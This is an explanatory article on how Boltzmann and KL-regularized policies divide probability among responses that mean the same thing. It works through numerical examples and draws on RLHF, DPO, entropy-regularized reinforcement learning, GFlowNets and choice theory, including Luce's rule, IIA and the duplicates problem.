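# How Boltzmann Policies Split Probability Among Responses That Mean the Same Thing

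## What a Boltzmann policy is and where it is used

A Boltzmann policy is a rule for choosing randomly among options, where an option's probability rises exponentially with its score. The name comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system is in a particular state, based on that state's energy. Psychologists and economists use the same rule to model how people choose. In machine learning, it describes, in theory, the language model developers get when they train a chatbot for high scores while keeping it close to the model they started with. A language model's options are whole texts, and each text has its own score, even when several say the same thing.

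Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to cook tonight and wants the answer in five words or fewer. Risotto and leftovers would be equally good suggestions. There are few ways to suggest risotto beyond "Make a risotto," but many ways to suggest leftovers, such as "Eat the leftovers," "Use up your leftovers," and "Finish what's in the fridge." Each wording is a separate option for a Boltzmann policy, and the probabilities of the leftovers wordings add up. The chatbot may therefore recommend leftovers more often than risotto only because English has more ways to recommend them.

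### The rule

A response y is a complete text that a model could return to a prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the response. It may come from a person's rating, an automatic check of a mathematical answer, or a second network that predicts what people would prefer. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, and the base policy π₀ is the language model before training on rewards. A meaning class is a set of responses that say the same thing for the purpose at hand. The three sentences about leftovers form one class for a hungry user, but perhaps not for a linguist studying their wording.

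The Boltzmann policy gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. If the base policy treats all responses alike, it drops out. The temperature β sets how much a difference in reward counts. Take two responses with rewards 2 and 1 and equal base probabilities. At β = 1 their weights are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so the better one gets 73 percent. At β = 0.25 the weights are exp(8) and exp(4), and the better one gets 98 percent. A base policy that starts out against the better response, at 20 to 80, pulls those figures down to 40 and 93 percent.

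(The temperature setting in many chatbots' programming interfaces is a relative of β. It acts on one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and it rescales the model's own next-token scores, with no reward for the whole response involved.)

Writers often shorten all this to "reward-proportional," which invites a mix-up with a different rule. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe people as choosing "in proportion to their (exponentiated) reward," with the decisive word in parentheses. Raw reward-proportional sampling leaves out the exponential and picks y with probability proportional to r(y) itself. The two rules react differently when someone changes the scale on which rewards are measured:

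| Rewards of the two responses | Better response's share, Boltzmann at β = 1 | Better response's share, raw proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 73% | 67% |
| 12 and 11 (10 added to both) | 73% | 52% |
| 20 and 10 (both multiplied by 10) | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 and −1 | 95% | undefined |

Boltzmann probabilities depend on the gap between rewards, raw ones on the ratio, and the raw rule needs rewards that are never negative.

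The raw rule is used mainly in generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules piece by piece. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced them as a way to sample finished objects in proportion to a positive reward instead of searching for the single best one. *GFlowState* (2026), which is about visualizing their training, describes them the same way. The two rules can give the same distribution. In *Trajectory balance* (2022), the reward is exp(−energy), so sampling in proportion to it is Boltzmann sampling on the negative energy.

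*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that applying the exponential rule to whole sequences of actions favors end states that many sequences reach, whereas a GFlowNet ties an end state's probability to its reward regardless of how many sequences lead there. A language model writing from left to right has only one way to produce each token sequence, so this bias doesn't affect token sequences, but it does favor meanings that many token sequences can express.

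### Four origins

The oldest source is a theory of human choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a positive value v, and a person picks it with probability equal to its share of the total value on offer. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, interpret v as a measure of desirability. Luce's rule rests on the axiom that the chance of ordering minestrone from a full menu equals the chance of ordering any soup from it, times the chance of picking minestrone from a menu of only those soups. The odds between two dishes therefore do not depend on what else is on the menu, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that writing u = ln v turns the rule into the multinomial logit model of economics, which is the Boltzmann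 rule at temperature 1. The two forms fit exactly the same choices, so the difference between sampling in proportion to a number and in proportion to its exponential matters only once someone has fixed which number is the reward.

Robotics researchers use Boltzmann policies to infer what a person wants from what the person does. They assume a "noisily rational" human, who usually picks high-reward options but sometimes picks worse ones. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models many kinds of behavior this way, including demonstrations, comparisons, and pushing a robot's arm aside. For example, switching a robot off is evidence that its planned motion had a low reward, because the person could have done nothing. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward after each choice. In this literature β usually multiplies the reward, so, unlike with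 a temperature, a higher value means a more rational person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating a person's rationality, which means setting β too high, is especially harmful to the inferred reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the noise model itself, because random noise does not capture the systematic ways people depart from the optimum, such as loss aversion and framing effects.

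A third way to derive the rule is to have an agent maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Entropy measures unpredictability as the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses. With k possible responses, it ranges from zero when one is certain to log k when all are equally likely. Maximizing expected reward plus β times entropy yields the Boltzmann policy with no base policy in it. For example, take the two responses with rewards 2 and 1, at β = 1. Always giving the better one scores 2 with no bonus. An even split scores 1.5 plus 0.69, or 2.19. The Boltzmann split of 73 to 27 scores 1.73 plus 0.58, or 2.31, the highest score of any split. Jeon and colleagues justify their model of people with a similar argument. Among all ways of choosing whose average reward is within a set distance of the best, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy.

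Language-model training mostly uses a fourth version, which penalizes leaving the base policy. Reward alone is a poor objective here. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that its optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring text, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. To compute the divergence, one samples responses from the new policy, divides each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus this penalty is the one given by the formula above, the base policy multiplied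 by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the penalty becomes the entropy bonus, up to a constant, when the base policy is uniform, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result that control theorists already had.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective applies to rewards that reflect human preference and rewards from checkable answers, but that many practical algorithms optimize only a proxy for it. Some drop the explicit penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, still find the formula a reasonable model of such training, because such training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to convergence. A trained chatbot is therefore at best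 an approximate Boltzmann policy. Calculations from the formula describe the policy that training aims for, and how close a given model comes to it has to be measured.

### Where the reward comes from

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, then learns scores that make those choices likely. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

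exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators are predicted to prefer a response 73 percent of the time when its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. The model is Luce's rule applied to two options. For longer lists, developers can include every listed response in the denominator, which gives the softmax. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the standard training loss in that general form. RLHF uses the exponential twice, first as an assumption about how annotators choose and later as the form of the trained policy. The two uses are independent, so a developer could fit rewards with Bradley–Terry and then have the chatbot always return the top-scoring response.

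Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the two stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimum of the KL-penalized objective and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term Z(x), a sum over every possible text, cancels because it is the same for both responses in a comparison and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. This leaves a formula for the annotators' choices in terms of the policy alone. Training becomes a classification problem that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards put in the wrong order. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy during training. In theory it has the same target as RLHF, though according to *Conditional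 Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), this depends on an implicit assumption.

### What "misallocation" assumes

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. Developers may pick the wrong target distribution, or training may miss the target they picked. Suppose the chatbot in the kitchen example matches the Boltzmann formula exactly and recommends leftovers three times out of four. Training has hit its target, so any objection to the three-to-one split is an objection to the target. A critic would have to say how much probability each meaning should get, and the formula doesn't specify that because meanings don't appear in it.

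One view is that equally good meanings should get equal shares of probability. Another is to keep the base policy's proportions except where they do harm. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a system that must never curse. Its target distribution removes texts that contain curses and keeps the rest in their original proportions. By that standard, a meaning with many wordings should keep whatever share its wordings had. The share of people who hold an opinion is not always the right guide either. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

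Xu and colleagues illustrate the complaint with the task of guessing a stranger's favorite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, the logit model gives each a probability of one half. Adding "feline" to the list lowers "dog" to one third, which they say makes no sense because "feline" is a synonym for "cat." As a claim about people, this can be tested by offering them the longer list and counting how many still pick "dog." There is no comparable fact to test a chatbot's policy against. If its designers want "dog" to stay at one half when a synonym for "cat" is added, they have to build that into the target.

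## How the number of paraphrases changes the split

Suppose the user who asked what to cook has fresh mushrooms, so that risotto is now the better suggestion. Each of the 3 wordings of "make risotto" (meaning A) has a reward of 2, and each of the 20 wordings of "eat the leftovers" (meaning B) has a reward of 1. If each meaning had only one wording, a Boltzmann policy with no base policy would choose A 73 percent of the time at β = 1. With 3 and 20 wordings, A's share ranges from about 13 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on the temperature.

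### Without a base policy

When n wordings all have reward r, their weights add up to n·exp(r/β). Suppose A has 3 wordings with reward 2, and B has 20 wordings with reward 1. At β = 1, A's total weight is 3·exp(2) = 22.2 and B's is 20·exp(1) = 54.4, so A gets 29 percent of the probability. A uniform base policy gives the same result.

The count can also go inside the exponential:

n · exp(r/β) = exp((r + β ln n)/β).

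A class of n wordings therefore gets the same probability as one response whose reward is higher by β·ln n. At β = 1 this bonus is 1.10 for A and 3.00 for B, so B's reward deficit of 1 becomes a lead of 0.90.

Lowering the temperature β shrinks the bonus. A's share is 29 percent at β = 1, 53 percent at β = 0.5, 89 percent at β = 0.25 and over 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. It approaches 100 percent as β approaches zero. At very high temperatures, rewards have almost no effect, and A's share is about 13 percent because it has 3 of the 23 responses.

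Lowering the temperature doesn't change the split when the rewards are equal. If risotto and leftovers both had a reward of 2, A would get 13 percent at every temperature. B also keeps the majority if A's reward is higher by less than β·ln(20/3), or about 1.9β. The effect of the number of paraphrases should therefore be easiest to see on prompts with several answers of about the same quality, such as requests for advice, a story or a name for a cat.

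When A's reward is clearly higher than B's, B needs many more wordings than A to be the more probable meaning at a low temperature. At β = 0.1, B would need about 66,000 wordings to match the probability of A, which has 3. A five-word suggestion can't be reworded that many ways, but a paragraph can, because 17 places where either of two synonyms fits already give 131,072 wordings. Each such place adds β·ln 2 to the bonus, so meanings that take longer to express gain more.

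### Redundant actions in reinforcement learning

In theory, an agent that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus learns the Boltzmann policy without a base policy. Researchers who train agents for games and robots have therefore encountered the same effect, with duplicate actions in place of paraphrases. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives a minimal example with three actions, two of which lead to the same place. The entropy of the actions is highest when each has probability one third, so the agent reaches the shared destination two thirds of the time.

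They then tested this in a small maze of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and has 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. Its actions are up, down, left, and n identical copies of "right." As n grew, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, stopped reaching the goal and stayed near the start. Part of this failure comes from poor exploration. Until the agent finds the goal, it has only the entropy bonus to follow, which favors a uniform choice among actions. With 35 copies, a uniform choice selects "right" 92 percent of the time. Duplicates can therefore keep an agent from discovering a reward at all, which is a different problem from giving a known reward too little weight.

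Baram and colleagues change the bonus so that an action earns −log of the combined probability of all actions with the same outcome, rather than −log of its own probability. Extra copies of "right" then add nothing to the bonus. The modified agent reached the goal. On simulated robots, it did clearly better than SAC when rewards were rare and about the same when they were frequent. The method finds duplicates by training a model to guess the agent's action from the situations before and after it. Actions that explain the same change equally well count as one. The shared meaning of paraphrases doesn't show up as a change in the environment, so a language-model version would need another way to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

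*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) derives the β·ln n bonus for decisions made in steps. At a fork, one road leads straight to the exit and the other leads to a junction with n further roads, all ending at the exit. Every complete route earns the same reward. An agent with an entropy bonus values the junction β·ln n more than the direct road because the junction offers n equal choices, so it takes the direct road with probability 1/(n + 1).

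Another of their tests shows how abruptly the entropy bonus can outweigh the task reward. An agent has to cross a d-dimensional grid from one corner to the opposite one, with 2d possible moves and a loss of 1 point per step. At a temperature of 0.4, an agent with a standard entropy bonus takes a very long time to get out once the grid has more than six dimensions. This matches the bonus formula, since 0.4·ln(2d) first exceeds 1 at d = 7. At that point, an agent moving at random gains more from the bonus than it loses on each step.

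Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature in each situation by the logarithm of the number of actions available there. At the fork, the direct road's probability then stays at one third for any n of 2 or more, so the junction still gets twice the probability of the direct road.

Another correction changes the reward instead of the temperature. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) consider a program that builds three molecules from fragments and can assemble one of them in two orders. If all three have the same reward, an entropy bonus raises that molecule's probability from one third to one half. They prove that the bias disappears if the different routes to each molecule are assigned probabilities and β times the logarithm of the chosen route's probability is added to the reward. With two equally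 likely routes, this subtracts β·ln 2, which exactly cancels the bonus for having two routes. The same arithmetic works for paraphrases. Subtracting β·ln 3 from the reward of each wording of A and β·ln 20 from that of each wording of B brings A back to 73 percent at β = 1, but someone must first sort the wordings into classes and count them.

### The largest class is nonsense

A language model can output any sequence of tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. If an entropy bonus favors large classes, it should favor gibberish most, far more than any opinion with many paraphrases.

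Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, bounds the damage. For a policy that has reached the optimum, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

β · ln(number of possible responses / number of best responses).

If a policy is spread evenly over the M best responses, its expected reward plus β times its entropy equals the top reward plus β ln M. The optimal policy's total is at least as high, and its entropy can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of all responses. Its expected reward therefore falls short of the top reward by at most β ln(N/M). In the cooking example at β = 1, this bound is ln(23/3) = 2.04, and the actual shortfall is 0.71.

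For a language model, the bound is very large. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and responses of 4,096 tokens, uniformly random text has an entropy of about 48,800 nats. If the bonus sums the entropy of every token, that adds 49 points even at β = 0.001, while a correct answer to a math problem typically gets a reward of 1. If the checker checks only the final answer, the optimal policy in theory writes several thousand random tokens followed by the right answer.

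Actual training starts from a sensible model and stops long before this optimum, but experiments have moved models toward it. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, its first-token probabilities were nearly uniform over the vocabulary and its answers had become largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided this but brought little benefit. In their main comparison, average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 44.5 percent with an ordinary entropy bonus and 44.2 percent without one.

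The problem gets worse as responses get longer. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a response of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 0.001, this probability is 60 percent for 512 tokens and under 2 percent for 4,096. They trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points when responses could have up to 32 tokens, and by 64.1 points, from a baseline of 64.12 percent, when they could have up to 512. On competition math problems, milder coefficients helped at 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried hurt at 4,096 or more.

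All three papers respond by computing the entropy only over tokens that are plausible under the model. In one variant, Huang and colleagues use just the two most likely tokens at each position. The restriction keeps probability away from gibberish but does nothing about paraphrases, since two plausible synonyms still count as two options. How much this affects a chatbot depends on whether its developers use an entropy bonus. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), researchers report strong results both with and without one.

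### Raw reward-proportional sampling

If the policy samples in proportion to reward, a class of n wordings that each have reward r has weight n·r. The weights are 6 for A and 20 for B, so A gets 23 percent. This policy has no temperature to lower, but raising the rewards to a power has a similar effect. With cubed rewards, the weights are 24 and 20, and A gets 55 percent.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* proves that a sampler that treats each sequence of steps as a separate outcome produces an object with probability proportional to n times its reward, where n is the number of sequences that can produce it. Larger molecules can be assembled in more orders, so such a sampler can favor them exponentially. GFlowNets avoid this bias only if they treat identical objects produced by different sequences as the same object. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*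 (2025) finds that in graph generation, where different actions can produce equivalent graphs, an uncorrected GFlowNet samples highly symmetric graphs too rarely and symmetric fragments too often. Rescaling the rewards fixes this. A GFlowNet that writes text would need a similar correction for paraphrases because it counts them as different objects.

### With a KL penalty

With the KL penalty used in most chatbot training, the number of wordings no longer affects the split. Suppose the base policy suggests risotto (A) 10 percent of the time and leftovers (B) 90 percent of the time. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.1·exp(2) = 0.74 and B's is 0.9·exp(1) = 2.45, so A gets 23 percent. Raw sampling gave the same figure by coincidence. If B's 90 percent is divided evenly among 20 wordings, each has a base probability of 4.5 percent, and with 200 wordings each has 0.45 percent, but the total is 90 percent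 either way, so B's weight stays the same.

The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. Let P(m) be the total probability that a policy gives to meaning m, and let π(y | m) be the probability of wording y once the meaning is settled. The probability of a response is the product of the two. The same holds for the base policy, with P₀ and π₀, so the log-ratio in the KL divergence splits into a sum:

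log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = log(P(m)/P₀(m)) + log(π(y | m)/π₀(y | m)).

Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(P ‖ P₀) + Σₘ P(m) · KL(π(· | m) ‖ π₀(· | m)).

The first term measures how far the policy has moved probability between meanings, and the second how far it has changed the mix of wordings within each meaning. If all wordings of a meaning have the same reward, changing their mix earns nothing and costs something. The optimal policy therefore keeps the base policy's mix, and the second term is zero. What remains is to maximize

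Σₘ P(m) · r(m) − β · KL(P ‖ P₀),

which is the original problem with meanings in place of responses. Its solution gives each meaning a probability proportional to P₀(m)·exp(r(m)/β), however many wordings it has.

Entropy has a chain rule too:

H(π) = H(P) + Σₘ P(m) · H(π(· | m)).

Here the second term does not drop out. The entropy within a class is highest, at ln n, when its n wordings are equally likely. An agent with an entropy bonus then earns β·ln n for visiting the class, whereas a KL penalty contributes at most zero within a class of any size.

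A KL penalty with a uniform base policy is equivalent to an entropy bonus, as noted earlier, so the split still depends on the number of wordings. The uniform base policy P₀ gives each of the 23 wordings an equal probability, which makes A's base share 3/23. If B gains a wording and P₀ becomes uniform over 24 responses, B's base share goes up. The invariance holds when wordings of the same meaning divide a fixed share of the base probability among themselves. At the fork in the road, for example, a base policy could choose between the two roads by a coin toss, and choose among the n further roads only after reaching the junction. A KL penalty toward that base policy would leave the direct road's probability at one half for every n.

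The formula also implies that equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had under the base policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared this prediction with training on a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, kept both regions in use at every positive strength of the KL penalty. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto the region the base policy slightly favored. The KL-penalized objective therefore preserves the ratio, but other training methods that start from the same base policy may not.

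Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* presents a related economic model, in which people must spend money or effort to learn what their options are worth. They choose according to a generalized logit rule that depends on prior beliefs as well as payoffs. The model treats duplicates as a single option because a person gains nothing by learning to tell apart two options that always have the same payoff.

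### Where the base shares come from

A KL penalty preserves the shares the base policy gives to meanings, so the number of wordings can still matter if it influenced those shares. In the extreme case, the base policy is uniform over the 23 wordings and A starts at 13 percent. The KL-penalized policy then gives A 29 percent at β = 1, the same as with an entropy bonus.

In the text that language models learn from, how often something is recommended may not depend on how many ways there are to phrase it, because people usually decide what to recommend before they decide how to word it. If one writer in ten recommends risotto, risotto makes up a tenth of the recommendations whether writers use three phrases or thirty, and a model that reproduces the text faithfully will give risotto a tenth of the probability.

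Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, assessed how faithful models are by measuring the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of four models coincided more often than human answers in large social surveys, with median model-to-human ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough survey data, all four models had ratios close to 1. They also prove that the gap between a model and its target on this measure can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them. The bound still applies if answers count as coinciding whenever they mean the same thing. Two distributions can match on this measure and still put most of their probability on different meanings, but if the KL divergence goes to zero, the probability of each meaning must match too.

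A well-trained base policy takes its shares from its data, and data preparation is one way the number of paraphrases can affect those shares. Suppose a developer deletes exact repeats from a collection of recommendations. A hundred copies of "Make a risotto" shrink to one, while a hundred different ways of suggesting leftovers all remain. Each meaning's share of the cleaned data then depends on how many wordings it has, and a model that learns the data perfectly reproduces those shares. A KL penalty toward that model would carry the imbalance into the final chatbot.

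### When some wordings score higher than others

So far every wording of a meaning has had the same reward. Real scores vary, because some wordings are clearer or politer and because reward models make errors. The optimal policy then changes the mix within a class in favor of the high-scoring wordings and pays a KL penalty for doing so. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, use the general formula for the best possible trade-off, which they apply to single tokens. Applied to a meaning class, it gives the class an effective reward of

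V(m) = β · ln(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base policy's wordings of m).

The class's weight is P₀(m)·exp(V(m)/β), which equals its base share times the base-average of exp(r/β).

Because the exponential curves upward, a reward above the mean raises this average more than a reward equally far below the mean lowers it. Variation in reward among a class's wordings therefore increases the class's share even when its mean reward stays the same. In the cooking example with base shares of 10 and 90 percent, A gets 45 percent at β = 0.5 if all of B's wordings have a reward of 1. If half of B's base probability is on wordings with a reward of 2 and half on wordings with a reward of 0, B's mean is still 1, but A's share drops to 18 percent.

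If the scores within a class follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, their variation multiplies the class's weight by exactly exp(σ²/(2β²)). If two classes have equal base shares and equal mean rewards, but one has constant scores and the other has σ = 1, then at β = 0.5 the factor is exp(2) = 7.4, and the variable class's share rises from 50 to 88 percent. At β = 1 it would rise to only 62 percent. The variation has the same effect as adding σ²/(2β) to the class's mean reward. This bonus grows as the temperature β falls, while the duplicate bonus, β·ln n, shrinks. Lowering β to reduce the effect of duplicates may therefore increase the effect of variation within classes.

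The Gaussian formula assumes that a class has enough wordings for some to score in the upper tail. At σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the wordings the policy chooses should average 2 standard deviations above the class mean. Only about 2 percent of Gaussian scores are that high, and a class of 20 wordings will often contain none. The effective reward cannot exceed the score of the best wording, so small classes usually gain less than the formula predicts.

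The number of wordings can therefore matter in another way, even under a KL penalty. If each new wording has its own score, a larger class has more chances at a high one, though splitting a wording into copies with the same score still changes nothing. The best of 20 Gaussian scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3 only 0.85. At low temperatures, where the best wording has most of its class's probability, B would have an advantage of about one standard deviation.

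Whether that is a fault depends on what the scores measure. If some ways of suggesting leftovers really are more helpful, the policy should favor them, and B should gain probability as a result. If the differences are reward model errors, the policy gives more probability to wordings whose scores are too high, and B gains probability even though users don't get better responses.

### When duplicates matter

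| Rule | Weight of a class | A's share in the example | Effect of the number of wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, no base policy or a uniform one | n·exp(r/β) | 29% at β = 1, 53% at β = 0.5 | Acts like extra reward of β·ln n |
| The same, as β approaches 0 | n·exp(r/β) | Approaches 100% | Matters only in ties, which it decides |
| Raw reward-proportional | n·r | 23% | Multiplies the weight, with no temperature to reduce it |
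| KL penalty, equal rewards within each class | P₀·exp(r/β) | 23% at β = 1 with base shares of 10% and 90% | None, unless it shaped the base shares |
| KL penalty, rewards that vary within a class | P₀ · base-average of exp(r/β) | 18% at β = 0.5 if B's rewards are split between 0 and 2, against 45% if they are all 1 | Indirect: more wordings give more chances at a high score |

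## The independence objection and the nested logit model

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem of duplicates in 1960, in a review of the book that had set out Luce's choice rule a year earlier. He objected to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Economists later responded with the nested logit model, which groups similar options and discounts the number of options in each group. The same discount can be added to a chatbot's training objective, where it shrinks the advantage of meanings with many wordings, but some of the advantage remains when the scores contain errors.

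### Odds that ignore the rest of the menu

A menu is the list of options someone can choose from. IIA holds if, for any two options a and b and any two menus S and T that contain both,

π(a | S) / π(b | S) = π(a | T) / π(b | T).

The softmax rule, which is the Boltzmann policy without a base policy, implies IIA. The menu affects its probabilities only through the sum Z, and Z cancels:

π(a | S) / π(b | S) = [exp(r(a)/β) / Z(S)] / [exp(r(b)/β) / Z(S)]

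= exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Suppose a menu consists of "Make a risotto," with a reward of 2, and "Eat the leftovers," with a reward of 1. At β = 1 the odds are 2.72 to 1, so risotto gets 73 percent of the probability. Adding the other 2 wordings for risotto and the other 19 for leftovers keeps the odds between the two original sentences at 2.72 to 1. But together those two sentences now get only 13 percent of the probability, while the 19 added wordings for leftovers get 67 percent.

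The set of texts a chatbot could write is fixed, but a word limit or a filter shrinks it. IIA then has practical effects, even for a policy with a base policy. For example, the no-cursing target described earlier removes texts that contain curses and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. An opinion that people mostly express with curses would lose most of its probability, even though polite ways of expressing it remain.

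### Debreu's recordings and the two buses

In his review, Debreu imagines a listener choosing among three recordings. One is of Debussy's string quartet, and the other two are of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks the Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and picks each Beethoven recording with probability 1/2 when choosing between those two.

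Luce's rule determines the probabilities when all three recordings are on offer. Their values must be in the proportion 3 : 2 : 2, so Debussy gets 3/7, or 43 percent. The listener would then favor Debussy when there is one recording of the symphony and Beethoven when there are two. More plausibly, Debussy stays at about 60 percent and the two recordings of the symphony split the other 40.

Most economists now tell the story with buses. In *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021), a commuter takes the train or a red bus with equal probability. The city then introduces a blue bus. The commuter plausibly still takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Under Luce's rule, each option gets a third, so the train's share falls even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color. Blavatskyy (2023) uses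 a car instead of a train.

Gul and colleagues use a variant with three buses, each of which the commuter would pick over the train 60 percent of the time. If the commuter doesn't care about color, then when all four options are available, each bus should be chosen 20 percent of the time and the train 40 percent. The train is then chosen more often than any single bus, even though the commuter usually picks the bus when choosing between the train and just one bus. No Luce rule can produce this reversal. A Luce rule fitted to the direct comparisons would give the train 18 percent. Economists call this the duplicates problem, and according to Gul and colleagues, empirical research has since documented systematic violations of Luce's rule.

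The pet-guessing task described earlier, in which adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" lowers the probability of "dog" from one half to one third, is the same example with words instead of buses. Xu and colleagues contrast it with a population of equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers, who each choose at random among the words for their animal. In that population, "dog" stays at one half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences between texts violate IIA generally, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Such duplicates are much rarer among bus lines.

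A language model's base policy can violate IIA. Suppose a model gives "dog" and "cat" a probability of one half each, and a later version, trained on more text, gives "dog" one half and "cat" and "feline" a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" have doubled, as the odds of the train against the red bus did for the commuter. If all three answers earn the same reward, training with a KL penalty keeps those proportions. IIA causes trouble when each new wording adds its own full weight instead of sharing the weight of its synonyms.

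### Arrow's condition of the same name

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting also has a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires a group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how its members rank those two, and it involves no probabilities. Arrow used a related condition for individual choice, under which a person who picks an option from a menu should pick it again if other options are removed.

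Luce thought his choice axiom was the probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, while others put the two in different categories. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) proves that a chooser obeys Luce's axiom exactly when two conditions hold. The set of options the chooser sometimes picks must satisfy Arrow's condition, and when the menu shrinks, the surviving options in that set must keep their relative probabilities.

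The commuter choosing between the train and the buses meets the first requirement but not the second. Arrow's condition holds because every option on every menu has some chance of being chosen. With all three options available, the train has a probability of 1/2 and the red bus 1/4. Removing the blue bus and rescaling would give the train 2/3, but the commuter still takes it half the time. A developer who wants paraphrases to count as one option can therefore reject Luce's version of independence and still have a policy that is consistent in Arrow's sense.

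The theorem is also consistent with how duplicates behave at low temperatures. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that as the noise in a person's choices vanishes, only the best options keep any probability, and Luce's formula serves only to break ties among them. Likewise, as the temperature β approaches zero, duplicates affect a Boltzmann policy only when responses tie for best.

### Independent noise

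The softmax rule follows from a model in which people always choose what they like best, but their tastes vary in ways an observer can't see. A person values option y at r(y) + ε(y) and picks the option with the highest total. In a version that Xu and colleagues describe, the options are dinner recipes, r(y) is a recipe's general appeal, and ε(y) is one diner's particular liking for it. The model assumes that ε is drawn independently for every recipe from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

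The softmax formula then takes one integral. Let S be the sum of exp(r) over the menu. The probability density that y comes out at exactly t while every other option falls below t is

exp(r(y) − t) · exp(−S · exp(−t)).

Integrating over all t gives exp(r(y))/S. This is the rule at β = 1, and multiplying the noise by β gives the other temperatures.

The same mathematics shows that the best of n options with equal rewards also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by ln n. The duplicate bonus of β·ln n from the previous section is therefore the gain from drawing the noise n times independently for the same meaning. Leftovers, with 20 wordings, get 20 draws, while risotto gets 3. But a diner who is sick of leftovers will dislike them however they are worded, so the noise on two paraphrases is almost identical, and taking the best of 20 such draws adds almost nothing over a single draw.

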